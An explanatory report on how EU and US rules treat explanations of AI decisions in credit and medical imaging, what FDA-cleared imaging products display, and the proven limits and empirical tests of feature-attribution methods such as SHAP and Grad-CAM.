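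The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force six days earlier, postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety legislation. Articles 13 and 14 are in the chapter on high-risk systems, so they are postponed too.

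Article 86 is in a different chapter, on enforcement and remedies. The European Commission's Omnibus proposal of November 2025 listed only sections of the high-risk chapter for delay. On that wording, the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk are in the postponed chapter, so a deployer can argue that no one can use the right yet because no system counts as high-risk. A refused borrower would do better to rely on the GDPR and the credit directive for now, also because Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the right. It will probably matter more to job applicants and benefit claimants than to borrowers.

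Article 86 will matter least to patients because it covers only the uses listed in Annex III, few of which are medical. The main one is software that triages emergency patients. If a program that marks pneumonia on a chest X-ray counts as high-risk, it is normally because the program is a medical device, so a patient whose doctor relied on it has no right to an explanation under this article.

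## What regulators ask of medical devices and what cleared products display

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, must clear a program that marks pneumonia on X-rays before hospitals can buy it. The FDA's records show that it could rarely have relied on attribution maps when clearing such programs, so faults in the maps would rarely undermine its decisions. At least 59% of the image-reading AI products it had cleared by October 2023 displayed no explanation of any kind, and for the others it asked mainly for evidence of accuracy.

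### The routes to market

In the United States, most AI devices go through the FDA's 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer picks a product already legally on sale, called the predicate, and shows that its own is "substantially equivalent". The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the difference must not raise new questions of safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer must show that its product is as safe and effective as the predicate. An AI product can be equivalent to one that contains no AI, according to the FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The manufacturer has to describe and test its algorithm, but the comparison does not require it to explain individual outputs.

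A new kind of device with low or moderate risk has no predicate, so its manufacturer submits a De Novo request and must show directly that the device is safe and effective. Later products can then use it as their predicate. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) point out in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that the vast majority of AI devices took the 510(k) route, so most "FDA-approved" AI is only cleared. They add that if nobody tested a predicate thoroughly, the devices cleared on the basis of it inherit the gap in evidence and pass it on to their own successors.

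### What each kind of software may show

The FDA sorts image-reading software by what it does for the clinician, and this largely determines what appears on the screen.

| Type | What it does | Does it show where the finding is? |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Flags a suspicious scan so that a clinician reads it sooner | No |
| Detection | Marks possible lesions while a clinician reads the scan | Yes |
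| Diagnosis | Gives a score or category for a disease | It does not search the whole scan for lesions |
| Detection and diagnosis | Marks possible lesions and scores them | Yes |
| Autonomous | Interprets the scan without a clinician | Its task does not require it |

The regulation for triage software describes a product that does not mark or highlight any location on the original image. An alert about a possible brain haemorrhage is only supposed to affect when a radiologist reads the scan, whereas a mark on the image affects how they read it. FDA guidance from 2022 defines detection software as anything meant to "identify, mark, highlight, or in any other manner direct attention to" parts of an image. A triage product that added a heat map would therefore function as detection software and would need evidence for that use.

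The main study for a triage product tests the software without a clinician. The FDA has also warned health care providers against relying too heavily on alerts from triage software that looks for blocked large arteries in the brain, reminding them that these products do not diagnose anything and cannot rule out a blockage.

Under the 2022 guidance, manufacturers of detection software should describe the algorithm, the training data, the reference standard and the rule for deciding when a mark counts as correct. The guidance also covers testing the software alone and testing clinicians who use it. None of its headings is about explaining why the software made a particular mark.

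In a reader study, several doctors interpret the same scans with and without the software. The study measures doctor, model and marks together, so the results should show if the marks mislead doctors often enough to lower their accuracy. A good result does not establish that the marks are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, whose random highlights helped people judge when to trust it, would pass such a test.

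The FDA accepted IDx-DR, the first autonomous software it authorised, because of its error rates. One might most expect regulators to insist on an explanation for this kind of software, because no doctor checks the result before it reaches the patient. IDx-DR screens people with diabetes for eye disease, which was still the only purpose for which the FDA had authorised autonomous software by October 2023. It went through the De Novo route in 2018 after a trial with 900 patients in primary care offices, where it caught about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly passed about 90% of those without. Its output is a recommendation either to see an eye specialist or to come back for another test in a year.

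### What cleared products display

Between January 2016 and October 2023, the FDA issued 140 clearances for 104 products that use deep learning to triage, detect or diagnose disease in medical images. Some products were cleared more than once because their manufacturers updated them. Triage software made up 59% of the products and detection software 19%. The mix varied greatly by disease. The 14 products for breast cancer included every type except autonomous software, while the 14 for bleeding inside the skull were all triage software.

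The most common approach was to give no explanation, followed by localization using boxes or heat maps. Five products described a finding in words, such as "round", and five gave a measurement, such as a diameter of 2 centimetres. One showed the doctor similar images from its training data. None offered a counterfactual explanation, which would be an altered version of the scan that the model classifies differently.

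Under these categories, any extra output that might help a clinician understand or trust the result counts as an explanation, even a box around a lump that gives no reason why the lump looks malignant. Boxes and heat maps share a category, so the number of products with true attribution maps is unknown. It is at most about 43 of the 104, because the other 61 or so were triage products, which displayed no explanation. It is probably far lower, since many of the 43 draw boxes.

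The figures are three years old and leave out general image-processing software. The FDA's total of authorised AI devices has roughly doubled since then, from 691 at the end of 2023 to 1,357 in December 2025. Newer products may well display more, although the rule for triage software has not changed.

### A trained detector is not an attribution map

A coloured region on a scan can come from two quite different procedures. In the first, developers train a network on scans on which radiologists have outlined the lesions. The network learns to output the coordinates of a box along with a score, and training penalises it for boxes in the wrong place. A common measure of success is the overlap between the predicted box $A$ and the radiologist's box $B$:

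$$\frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)}$$

The location is then a prediction like any other, and testing gives it an error rate.

In the second procedure, developers train a network only on labels for whole scans, such as "cancer" or "no cancer", then use a method such as Grad-CAM to estimate which regions affected the answer. Because this training doesn't teach the network to locate lesions, the map can miss them. It can also misidentify the regions that affected the answer.

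Saige-Dx, DeepHealth's program for reading mammograms, appears to belong to the first kind. According to the summary that the FDA (2026) published with its clearance letter of 15 June, the software draws a box around each suspicious finding and gives it a level of suspicion, then uses these findings to work out a level for the whole case. The boxes are therefore a step towards the overall result, unlike a post-hoc map.

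Even so, the box shows the doctor only which patch of tissue raised the level of suspicion for the case, not why the software scored it as suspicious. A network's score for the finding may also depend on tissue outside the box, or on a label that the technician left in the corner of the image. In principle, someone could compute an attribution map for the score of a single box, but it would raise the usual questions about faithfulness.

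An overlay can be a tested prediction or a post-hoc estimate, and the two can look the same. A network trained on outlined lesions can output a probability for every pixel, and software can colour these probabilities to look just like a Grad-CAM map, which is a post-hoc estimate. A radiologist who wants to know which kind a heat map is has to ask the manufacturer.

DeepHealth's evidence for the new version was about performance. Unlike the predicate, an earlier version of Saige-Dx, the new version could read mammograms from Siemens machines and compare a scan with the patient's previous one. The company ran two studies on stored images, one with 2,425 mammograms and one with 684 patients who had both a current and an earlier scan. Radiologists who had not seen the software's output confirmed which patients had cancer and where the tumours were. The main measure was the area under the curve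 (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen cancer case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without cancer. Both studies tested whether performance with the new kind of data was non-inferior to performance without it, meaning no worse by more than a margin set in advance.

Both studies met their targets, and DeepHealth found similar trends across age groups, breast densities, ethnic groups and machines. But the public summary gives no AUC, sensitivity or specificity, so a doctor can't tell from it how accurate the software is. Such omissions are common among the 691 AI devices cleared through 2023. Nearly half had summaries that left out the study design, and only 24% reported sensitivity.

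### The FDA's advice on explanations

The FDA has addressed explanation tools most directly in its draft guidance of January 2025. Appendix B says these tools can make a model more transparent and users more confident in its output, but could "significantly mislead users" if they are not well designed and validated for their intended users. Manufacturers should therefore validate "explainability metrics and visualizations through appropriate testing".

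The draft does not define appropriate testing. The phrase about intended users suggests a usability test, in which the manufacturer checks whether doctors interpret the display correctly. An unfaithful map could pass such a test. If it always put a red patch on the lower right lung, doctors might all understand it to mean that the model had relied on that area, even when it had not. A test of faithfulness would have to examine the model as well as the doctors, which the word "metrics" allows but does not require.

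In Appendix D, the FDA explains why it worries about misunderstanding. A user can follow a simple decision tree from start to finish, but it may not be feasible to fully explain a deep neural network's recommendation, even to someone who has the inputs, nodes and weights. Users may be unable to check for themselves whether the output is appropriate. The agency expects checking to be harder when users have little training or must act urgently, when there is no evident biological mechanism, and when updates change the model.

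The same draft reports that appropriate transparency information more than doubled people's willingness to use a device. The FDA presents this as a benefit, which it is if the information is accurate. But a misleading map might increase willingness just as much, which is a good reason to test maps before release.

None of this is binding. The document is marked as not for implementation, and even in final guidance the FDA uses "should" for things it recommends but does not require. In its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, the FDA put the final version on the B-list, which it works on if resources permit. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that it moved up to the top priorities in the fiscal 2027 list, published on 1 October. In early December 2026 the document was still a draft. The FDA (2026) has also asked for comments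 on a separate discussion paper about devices that use generative AI.

In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) jointly published guiding principles on transparency for machine-learning devices. They define transparency as clear communication of a device's intended use, development and performance and, "when available", its logic. They define logic as how the device reached a result, and explainability as the degree to which a person can understand that logic. The regulators therefore expect manufacturers to communicate performance but accept that there may be no logic to communicate. The phrase "when available" is similar to "where applicable" in Article 13 of the EU's AI Act.

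### Where an explanation can replace FDA review

One provision of US device law rewards explanations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device, so its manufacturers do not need FDA clearance for it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets this exemption. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one issued on 6 January, according to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

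Software must meet four conditions to avoid being classed as a device. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, explains that the first excludes anything that processes or analyses a medical image or a signal from a diagnostic test or monitor. A program that reads chest X-rays is therefore a device even if it explains its results well. According to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, the software must also work with medical information, support or make recommendations to a health care professional, and be intended to let that professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

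Suppose a program recommends an antibiotic based on a patient's age, kidney function and allergies. If it displays those facts next to the relevant passage of a published guideline, the doctor can work through the same steps and reach their own conclusion. If a neural network makes the same recommendation with a list of Shapley values, the doctor can see that kidney function contributed most to the score, but cannot judge whether it deserved that much weight or whether the list correctly describes the model. The fourth condition does not mention attribution, and a manufacturer could argue that a ranked list is the basis for the recommendation. However, it is hard to see how a doctor could independently review that basis when the only account of it comes from the software.

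In the 2022 version of this guidance, the FDA asked manufacturers for a plain-language account of the software's logic, the data behind it and the results of its validation. Most of this is information about the system as a whole, which an attribution does not supply. According to the National Law Review, under the 2026 guidance the FDA will also consider how quickly the doctor must decide and how automated the software is. A doctor with two minutes to act can review very little, even with a good explanation.

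The exemption makes a poor explanation more dangerous than it would be in a cleared device, where the FDA has at least looked at the model's accuracy. In exempt software, the doctor's review is supposed to replace the agency's, so if the explanation is misleading, there may be no other check. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model as an example of what can go wrong with lightly tested software. More than half of US hospitals used the model, which they had adopted without FDA clearance. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

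### Europe's device rules

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, does not require software to explain its outputs. Manufacturers must show that their software meets general safety and performance requirements, including repeatable and reliable results, risk management, and verification and validation. They must also carry out a clinical evaluation to show that the output is relevant to the patient's condition, that the software computes it correctly, and that the software does what the manufacturer claims when clinicians use it on patients.

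How closely anyone checks this depends on the device's class. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen a patient's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, a notified body, usually a private certification company designated by a member state, assesses the manufacturer's evidence before the manufacturer can put a CE mark on the product and sell it throughout the EU.

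The general requirements indirectly cover a map or box on the screen because it is part of the product. The manufacturer must reduce the risk of errors in use as far as possible, including the risk that a map leads doctors to the wrong part of a scan. But nothing requires the manufacturer to test whether a map is faithful to the model. The AI Act's duties on transparency and human oversight will add to these rules from August 2028, with the limits described in the previous section.

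It is also harder to find out what European products display. The regulation requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, which leaves out most imaging software. American summaries may contain little detail, but they made it possible to count explanations product by product. Most of Europe's imaging AI has no equivalent official record.

### How far performance evidence can stand in for an explanation

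There is a reasonable case that regulators were right not to ask for explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it was effective. On this view, evidence that a device is accurate is a better reason to trust it than any explanation of how it produces its results, and an attribution map only distracts from how often the device is wrong.

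The argument depends on the quality of the evidence. AI devices rarely have to go through the large randomised trials usually required of new drugs. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They traced trial registration numbers from the FDA's summary pages to the public trial registry and published articles, and searched the medical literature for device names together with outcomes such as death and readmission.

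| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Trial of patient outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

Of the 34 trials, 28 had diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure as their main endpoint. Three measured processes, such as workflow efficiency, and the other three measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to function. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices, but only three of those had a registered trial.

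The true figures are probably somewhat higher. Abulibdeh and colleagues could not open every FDA summary, did not search systematically for unregistered studies, and had no access to manufacturers' unpublished tests. They also had no comparison group of devices without AI, so the shortage of trials may be common across the 510(k) route. Even if they missed nine in ten outcome trials, the true number would be about 30, or 2% of devices.

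Accuracy has some value as a substitute for evidence of patient benefit. If software correctly flags a blocked artery in the brain and the patient gets treatment sooner, a benefit is plausible, and some studies have found that doctors read flagged scans faster. The link between accuracy and benefit is weaker in cancer screening, because finding more tumours can mean treating some that would never have caused harm.

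Accuracy figures can also mislead. The FDA's draft guidance describes two imaginary phone apps that use the same model to recognise a skin disease, one of which rejects more photos as poor quality. Suppose 100 photos show the disease. The model recognises it in 75 of the 80 easy photos and 5 of the 20 hard ones, so the app that accepts every photo scores 80%. The app that rejects the 20 hard photos scores 75 of 80, or 94%, although it helps fewer patients. The FDA advises manufacturers to examine the rejected photos and to calculate accuracy as if the model had failed on all of them, which here gives 75%.

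Shortcuts such as the chest drain cause a similar problem. A model that relies on the drain will score well on any test set in which most of the patients with collapsed lungs already have one. Testing it separately on patients without drains would reveal the fault, but someone would first have to think of drains. An attribution map could give a developer the idea, and the performance test would then show whether the model relies on them, so no one would have to trust the map.

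Problems do emerge after clearance. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 cleared AI devices in which 6% had been recalled, with nearly half of the recalls coming within a year of clearance. Manufacturers also send the FDA reports that doctors cannot see.

The lack of outcome trials weakens the case for relying on clearance alone, but maps cannot replace those trials. A map of one patient's scan does not show how often the model is wrong or whether patients do better when doctors use it. Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez, one of the study's authors, told a radiology news site that clearance "is the beginning of due diligence, not the end" (AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*). He advised hospitals to ask vendors for a trial's registration number and main endpoint, and to ask whether the patients in the validation study resembled their own and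 who was excluded.

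## What has been proved about the limits of feature attribution

A lender can run SHAP as Lundberg and Lee intended and still not know whether a slightly higher income would help a refused applicant. An attribution reduces a model's behaviour to one number per feature, and models that behave very differently can produce the same numbers. Since 2022, several groups of computer scientists have proved theorems about what this reduction leaves out. How much these results matter for a particular model depends on the theorems' assumptions.

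### One attribution, opposite advice

An attribution method is complete if its attributions sum to the change in the model's output from the baseline, or from the average output if the baseline is a group of people. For example, a credit model might use only income, scaled so that the baseline is 0 and the applicant is at 1. If the model predicts a repayment probability of $f(0) = 0.2$ for the baseline and $f(1) = 0.6$ for the applicant, a complete method has to attribute 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 to income.

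Many models fit this description. Here are two, which run in straight lines between the points shown:

| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1 (applicant) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1.1 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Attribution at 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A small raise helps the applicant under Model A and hurts them under Model B. Someone who sees only an attribution of +0.4 for income can't tell which model produced it. If they answer "a small raise would help" with probability $p$, they are right with probability $p$ for Model A and $1 - p$ for Model B. These sum to 1, so their average accuracy over the two models is 1/2, the same as if they had ignored the attribution and tossed a coin.

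Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that the same result holds for any number of features if the method is also linear. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, it gives each feature the credit for its own function.

The proof takes a model $f$ and alters it far away from the applicant. Let $g(x) = \sum_j g_j(x_j)$, where every $g_j$ is zero near the applicant but not around the baseline. The new model $f + g$ treats this applicant, and everyone similar, exactly as $f$ did. But its attributions are different, because its average output over the baseline group has changed:

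$$\phi_j(f + g) = \phi_j(f) - E[g_j(X_j)]$$

We can set each attribution to any value by choosing the functions $g_j$. We can therefore give two models identical attributions for every feature even if they behave in opposite ways near the applicant.

The theorem puts this in the language of diagnostic tests. Suppose someone uses attributions to decide whether a model has some local behaviour, such as a score that rises with income. Let sensitivity be their chance of detecting the behaviour in the least favourable model that has it, and specificity their chance of correctly ruling it out in the least favourable model that lacks it. Then

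$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

and a coin toss already achieves 1.

A feature can have an attribution of zero even when the model uses it, because the output can rise and fall by equal amounts between the baseline and the patient. A developer searching for shortcuts could therefore miss one by reading a zero as proof that the model ignores the feature.

The theorem depends on two assumptions. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood, or there is nowhere to alter the model. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to contain the altered ones, a condition that Bilodeau and colleagues say neural networks easily satisfy. The theorem also concerns the worst case. If a lender's models rarely behave like Model B, a positive attribution will usually go with a rising score, but the lender cannot identify the exceptions from the attribution alone.

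The theorem applies to SHAP and Integrated Gradients because both are complete and linear. It does not apply to plain gradients, which would give the correct result for this particular question, a slope of +0.4 for Model A and −0.4 for Model B. It also does not apply to Grad-CAM, whose cells do not sum to the model's output and which discards evidence against the class. The theorem is therefore a more direct problem for attributions in credit than for heat maps on X-rays.

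### How much a simpler model helps

Some models are not rich in this sense. On a traditional scorecard in which points rise in proportion to income, an attribution of 0.4 over a distance of 1 between the baseline and the applicant means a slope of 0.4 everywhere. A lender can also constrain a more complex model so that higher income never lowers the score. This rules out Model B, but the score could still climb to 0.6 early and then stay flat, so the applicant could not tell from the attribution whether a small raise would help.

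Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, turned this reply into a general theory for data in tables. They start with the set of models that the recipient thinks possible. Once the recipient has seen the prediction $f(x_0)$, only the models that agree with it remain, and the explanation then removes those that would have produced a different explanation. They call an explanation informative if the models left over are less complex as a group than before:

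$$\text{Rad}(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < \text{Rad}(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$$

Rad is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can fit random noise. An explanation that rules out a few models but leaves the rest just as flexible does not count.

By this standard, gradients give no useful information about a model to a recipient who knows only that it is differentiable, and SHAP gives none to a recipient who knows only that it is a decision tree. SHAP becomes informative when the tree is shallow, and gradients become informative when the model's slopes and curvature are small.

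Counterfactual explanations fail too unless the developer limits how fast the output can change. Suppose a lender approves scores above 0.5 and tells an applicant that an income of €40,000 would give a score of 0.6. Without a limit, the lender could still refuse the same applicant at €40,100. If the lender guarantees that the score never moves by more than 0.02 per €1,000, any income within €5,000 of €40,000 must also lead to approval, provided nothing else changes.

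Developers can therefore make an explanation informative by disclosing such limits, or by showing that it holds for a whole region around the applicant. Without either, Günther and colleagues call current post-hoc explanations "meaningless" and find it hard to imagine that they could satisfy Article 86 of the AI Act. This goes further than the theorem. A refused applicant doesn't need to understand the whole model, and it is useful for them to learn that €40,000 leads to approval, provided the lender has checked this. But the criticism is fair for an auditor, who wants to know how the model treats other people.

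### No local method is best everywhere

The gradient gave the right answer for a small raise, but no single method works for every question. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) showed why. They proved that eight popular methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP, Integrated Gradients and plain gradients, all fit a linear model to the complex one around a given input. The methods differ in which altered inputs they use and how they measure the mismatch between the two models.

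At income 1, the gradient of Model B gives a line that falls by 0.4 per unit. This line matches the model exactly between 0.5 and 1, but at 0 it predicts 1.0 when the true output is 0.2. Integrated Gradients gives a line that rises by 0.4 per unit from the baseline. That line is exact at 0 and 1, but it is 0.4 too low at the peak at 0.5, and it wrongly predicts that a raise would increase the output.

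The theorem generalises this. Let $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ be the smallest worst-case error that any model in the simple class $\mathcal{G}$ can achieve over all inputs. For Model B between 0 and 1, it is 0.2, because every straight line is at least that far from the curve somewhere. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is always another where its error is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$. This is unsurprising, because a straight line cannot follow a bend. An attribution without a stated neighbourhood is therefore incomplete.

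If the model is linear, the distance is zero and the theorem sets no limit on the methods, but they still compute different quantities. For a feature with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 4, the gradient is 0.1, while Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives 0.4. Han and colleagues prefer methods that recover the weight when the features are continuous, and methods that switch features on and off when they are binary. They argue that none of the eight methods suits features that take several separate values. Credit files contain many of these, including the number of missed payments.

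Their experiments also show that how well an explanation method scores can depend on the test used to validate it. They trained a neural network to predict countries' life expectancy from World Health Organization data, then altered the features that each method had ranked as least important. If a method ranks features well, altering these should barely change the output. LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did best when the features were replaced with zeros, but the gradient methods did best when random noise was added. A vendor could therefore choose the test that favours its own method.

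Grad-CAM is not one of the eight methods and does not fit the framework, but closely related methods show a similar effect. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) measured how much maps from chest X-ray networks overlapped before and after the last phase of training. InceptionV3 looked more stable than DenseNet201 with one method (0.78 against 0.70) but less stable with another (0.64 against 0.69).

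### Shapley values for features that don't matter

Shapley values have a uniqueness theorem behind them, which might seem to protect them from such arbitrariness. But the theorem takes the value function $v(S)$ as given, and SHAP's usual choice, the average output when only the features in $S$ are known, can produce strange results. The simplest example is in Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. It has two features, with all four combinations equally likely:

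| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the top row, feature 1 alone determines the output, which is 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. The average output is 0.75 when neither feature is known, 1 when only feature 1 is known, 1.25 when only feature 2 is known, and 1 when both are known. Learning feature 1 first raises the average by 0.25, and learning it second lowers the average by 0.25, so its Shapley value, the mean of these two changes, is zero. Learning feature 2 first raises the average by 0.5, and learning it second changes nothing, so its Shapley value is 0.25.

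In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one set of feature values that guarantees the model's output but would no longer do so if any value were removed. All other features are irrelevant, which means they are never needed to keep the output the same or to change it.

An earlier paper, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), examined whether irrelevant features could outrank relevant ones. Computer searches found examples with up to four yes-or-no features, and Huang and Marques-Silva then proved that for any number of features from four up, there is a model in which an irrelevant feature gets the largest Shapley value. In their four-feature example, the output is 1 only if feature 4 is on and exactly two of the other three are on. When all four are on, the output is 0, and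 feature 4 gets a Shapley value of 0.17 despite being irrelevant, while the three relevant features get −0.12 each.

A lender could avoid this mistake by listing only the features that lowered the score, because feature 4's value is positive, but that precaution doesn't always work. Létoffé and colleagues describe a model with three features and possible outputs of 0, 1, 4 and 7. In the case they explain, feature 1 alone fixes the output at 1, yet its Shapley value is zero, and the irrelevant feature 3 gets −0.5. If these outputs were credit scores and the lender refused anyone below 4, the lender's letter would list feature 3 as a reason and omit feature 1, which alone guaranteed the refusal. The same fault can occur with smooth models, not only those with a few separate outputs.

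It is unclear how often a relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero in practice. About 4.3 billion models are possible with five yes-or-no features, and the proofs guarantee that this happens in at least 14 of them. Huang and Marques-Silva call their bounds loose, and the true number may be far higher, but the proofs establish only that such models exist.

Anyone can check the arithmetic in the examples by hand, but people disagree about what the examples mean. NeurIPS, the conference that had published SHAP, rejected the 2023 paper. A defender of SHAP can correctly say that 0.25 measures how much learning feature 2 shifts the expected output, averaged over the order in which we learn the features. But people who receive a ranked list of reasons rarely have this measure in mind.

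### A repaired value function

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, also defend Shapley values and blame the value function instead. They set $v(S)$ to 1 if the features in $S$ are sufficient for the output, and to 0 otherwise. A feature's score is then zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. In the two-feature example, feature 1 gets 1 and feature 2 gets 0, as desired.

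Even with this repair, the attributions do not show an applicant what to change. If an applicant has both high debt and a recent default, each gets an attribution of one half, whether the lender refuses people with either problem or only people with both.

It is also hard to compute for complex models, because it requires proving that no possible input breaks the guarantee. The program that Létoffé and colleagues describe can check a sample of inputs instead, but its results then hold only for that sample. They compared its rankings with SHAP's on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), with most of the weight on the top three features. The average overlap was 0.84 for decision trees on a small dataset of iris flowers, but less than 0.1 for boosted trees on one larger dataset and zero for a network that read handwritten digits. The choice of value function clearly affects the rankings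 on real data, but the comparison cannot show which ranking is more useful.

### Features that carry the same information

Features in real data often overlap, as total debt and monthly repayments do. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when features are collinear, meaning that one is almost a multiple of another, no ranking can be at once faithful, stable and complete, where a complete ranking puts every pair of features in order. They checked the work with 305 theorems in Lean, a computer proof checker.

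Intuitively, a model can use either of two near-duplicate features equally well, so retraining it on slightly different data may switch it from one to the other. A ranking that follows each model faithfully will switch too, so the order of such a pair is effectively random. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging SHAP values over many trained models. This gives a more stable ranking, but it describes the group of models, while US credit law requires lenders to give the factors they actually scored. A lender could instead report the two features as one reason, which would often be more honest.

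Attribution maps can also mislead when a model uses suppressor variables, which improve its predictions although they have no statistical link to what it predicts. Suppose the brightness of a spot on an X-ray depends on disease and on the exposure of the film, while the brightness of an empty corner depends only on exposure. A good model will subtract the corner's brightness from the spot's to remove the effect of exposure. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, gradients, LIME, Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and even counterfactual explanations all give importance to such variables. A map that highlights the corner is faithful because the model does use it, but a doctor would be wrong to read the corner as a sign of disease.

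### When the explainer doesn't want a challenge

A developer debugging a model wants to find its faults, but a lender explaining a refusal would rather not give the applicant grounds to contest it. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt and colleagues (2022) argue that post-hoc explanations do not work in situations like the lender's, because the same decision has many defensible explanations and the interested party chooses which one to give.

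The lender chooses the attribution method, the baseline, the settings and the model itself, often from several models that are about equally accurate. If a factor the lender would rather not disclose ranks third under one defensible baseline and fifth under another, a lender who gives four reasons can choose the second baseline and leave the factor out without lying. Bordt and colleagues add that the lender doesn't need to design anything to deceive a particular explanation method, because the ordinary ambiguity of explanations is enough to allow this.

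The mathematics supports this argument about incentives, but the argument does not prove that lenders behave this way. It is stronger when the explainer has more freedom. A regulator could fix the method and baseline before anyone sees the results, and an examiner with access to the model could recompute the reasons. Either step would stop the lender from choosing among attributions, but neither would overcome the limits on what an attribution can show. The conflict is milder in a hospital, because doctors and patients both want the right diagnosis, but a manufacturer still benefits from maps that look convincing.

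### Asking the model directly

As a practical response to their impossibility theorem, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. This can work better than many complicated attribution methods. For example, a lender can test whether a small raise would help by changing the income entered from 1 to 1.1. That one extra run distinguishes Model A from Model B, which the attribution cannot do.

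Broader questions require running the model more times. To find out whether a feature affects the model's output for any application similar to an applicant's, the lender can sample many such applications and vary the feature in each. This requires access to the model, which the applicant does not have, so the applicant must rely on the lender to ask the right question and report the answer.

The altered inputs also have to be realistic, so a lender who raises an applicant's income in the input must also lower the debt-to-income ratio. This is harder with X-rays. To test whether a network relies on chest drains, a developer has to edit the drain out of the image, and the network may react to traces of the editing.

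## Tests of attribution maps on medical images

The theorems about complete and linear methods do not cover Grad-CAM, so the evidence on its reliability comes mainly from experiments in which researchers alter the network or the image and check whether the map changes as it should. In the best-known comparison on chest X-rays, none of the eight methods met all the criteria. Developers have nevertheless used maps to find real faults in their models.

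The experiments fall into four groups, and a method can do well in one and badly in another.

| Test | What researchers do | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Randomization | Scramble the network and see whether the map changes | The map may change and still be wrong |
| Localization | Compare the map with a radiologist's outline of the disease | The network may rely on something else |
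| Sensitivity and robustness | Alter the image slightly and compare the change in the output with the change in the map | The alterations may be unlike anything a hospital would meet |
| Deletion and insertion | Remove or restore the regions that the map ranks highest and record the output | The output may be reacting to the masking |

Many developers do not test their attribution maps. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a review of 14 studies, found that five judged their explanations only by whether they looked plausible. Seven measured explanation quality on their own data and two measured it on data from elsewhere. None examined how the explanations affected the people reading the scans.

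### Scrambling the network

An attribution map that looks the same after the network's learning is erased cannot explain what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) used this idea in two tests. The first test replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and recomputed the map at each step. The second trained a network to memorise shuffled labels for the training images, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

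The tested networks classified photographs, images of clothing and handwritten digits. Maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM changed when the networks' weights were scrambled. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map however many layers were scrambled. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model.

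With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers were scrambled, but the pattern of positive and negative attributions lost all relation to the original almost at once. An overlay that shows only the size of each attribution would hide this change.

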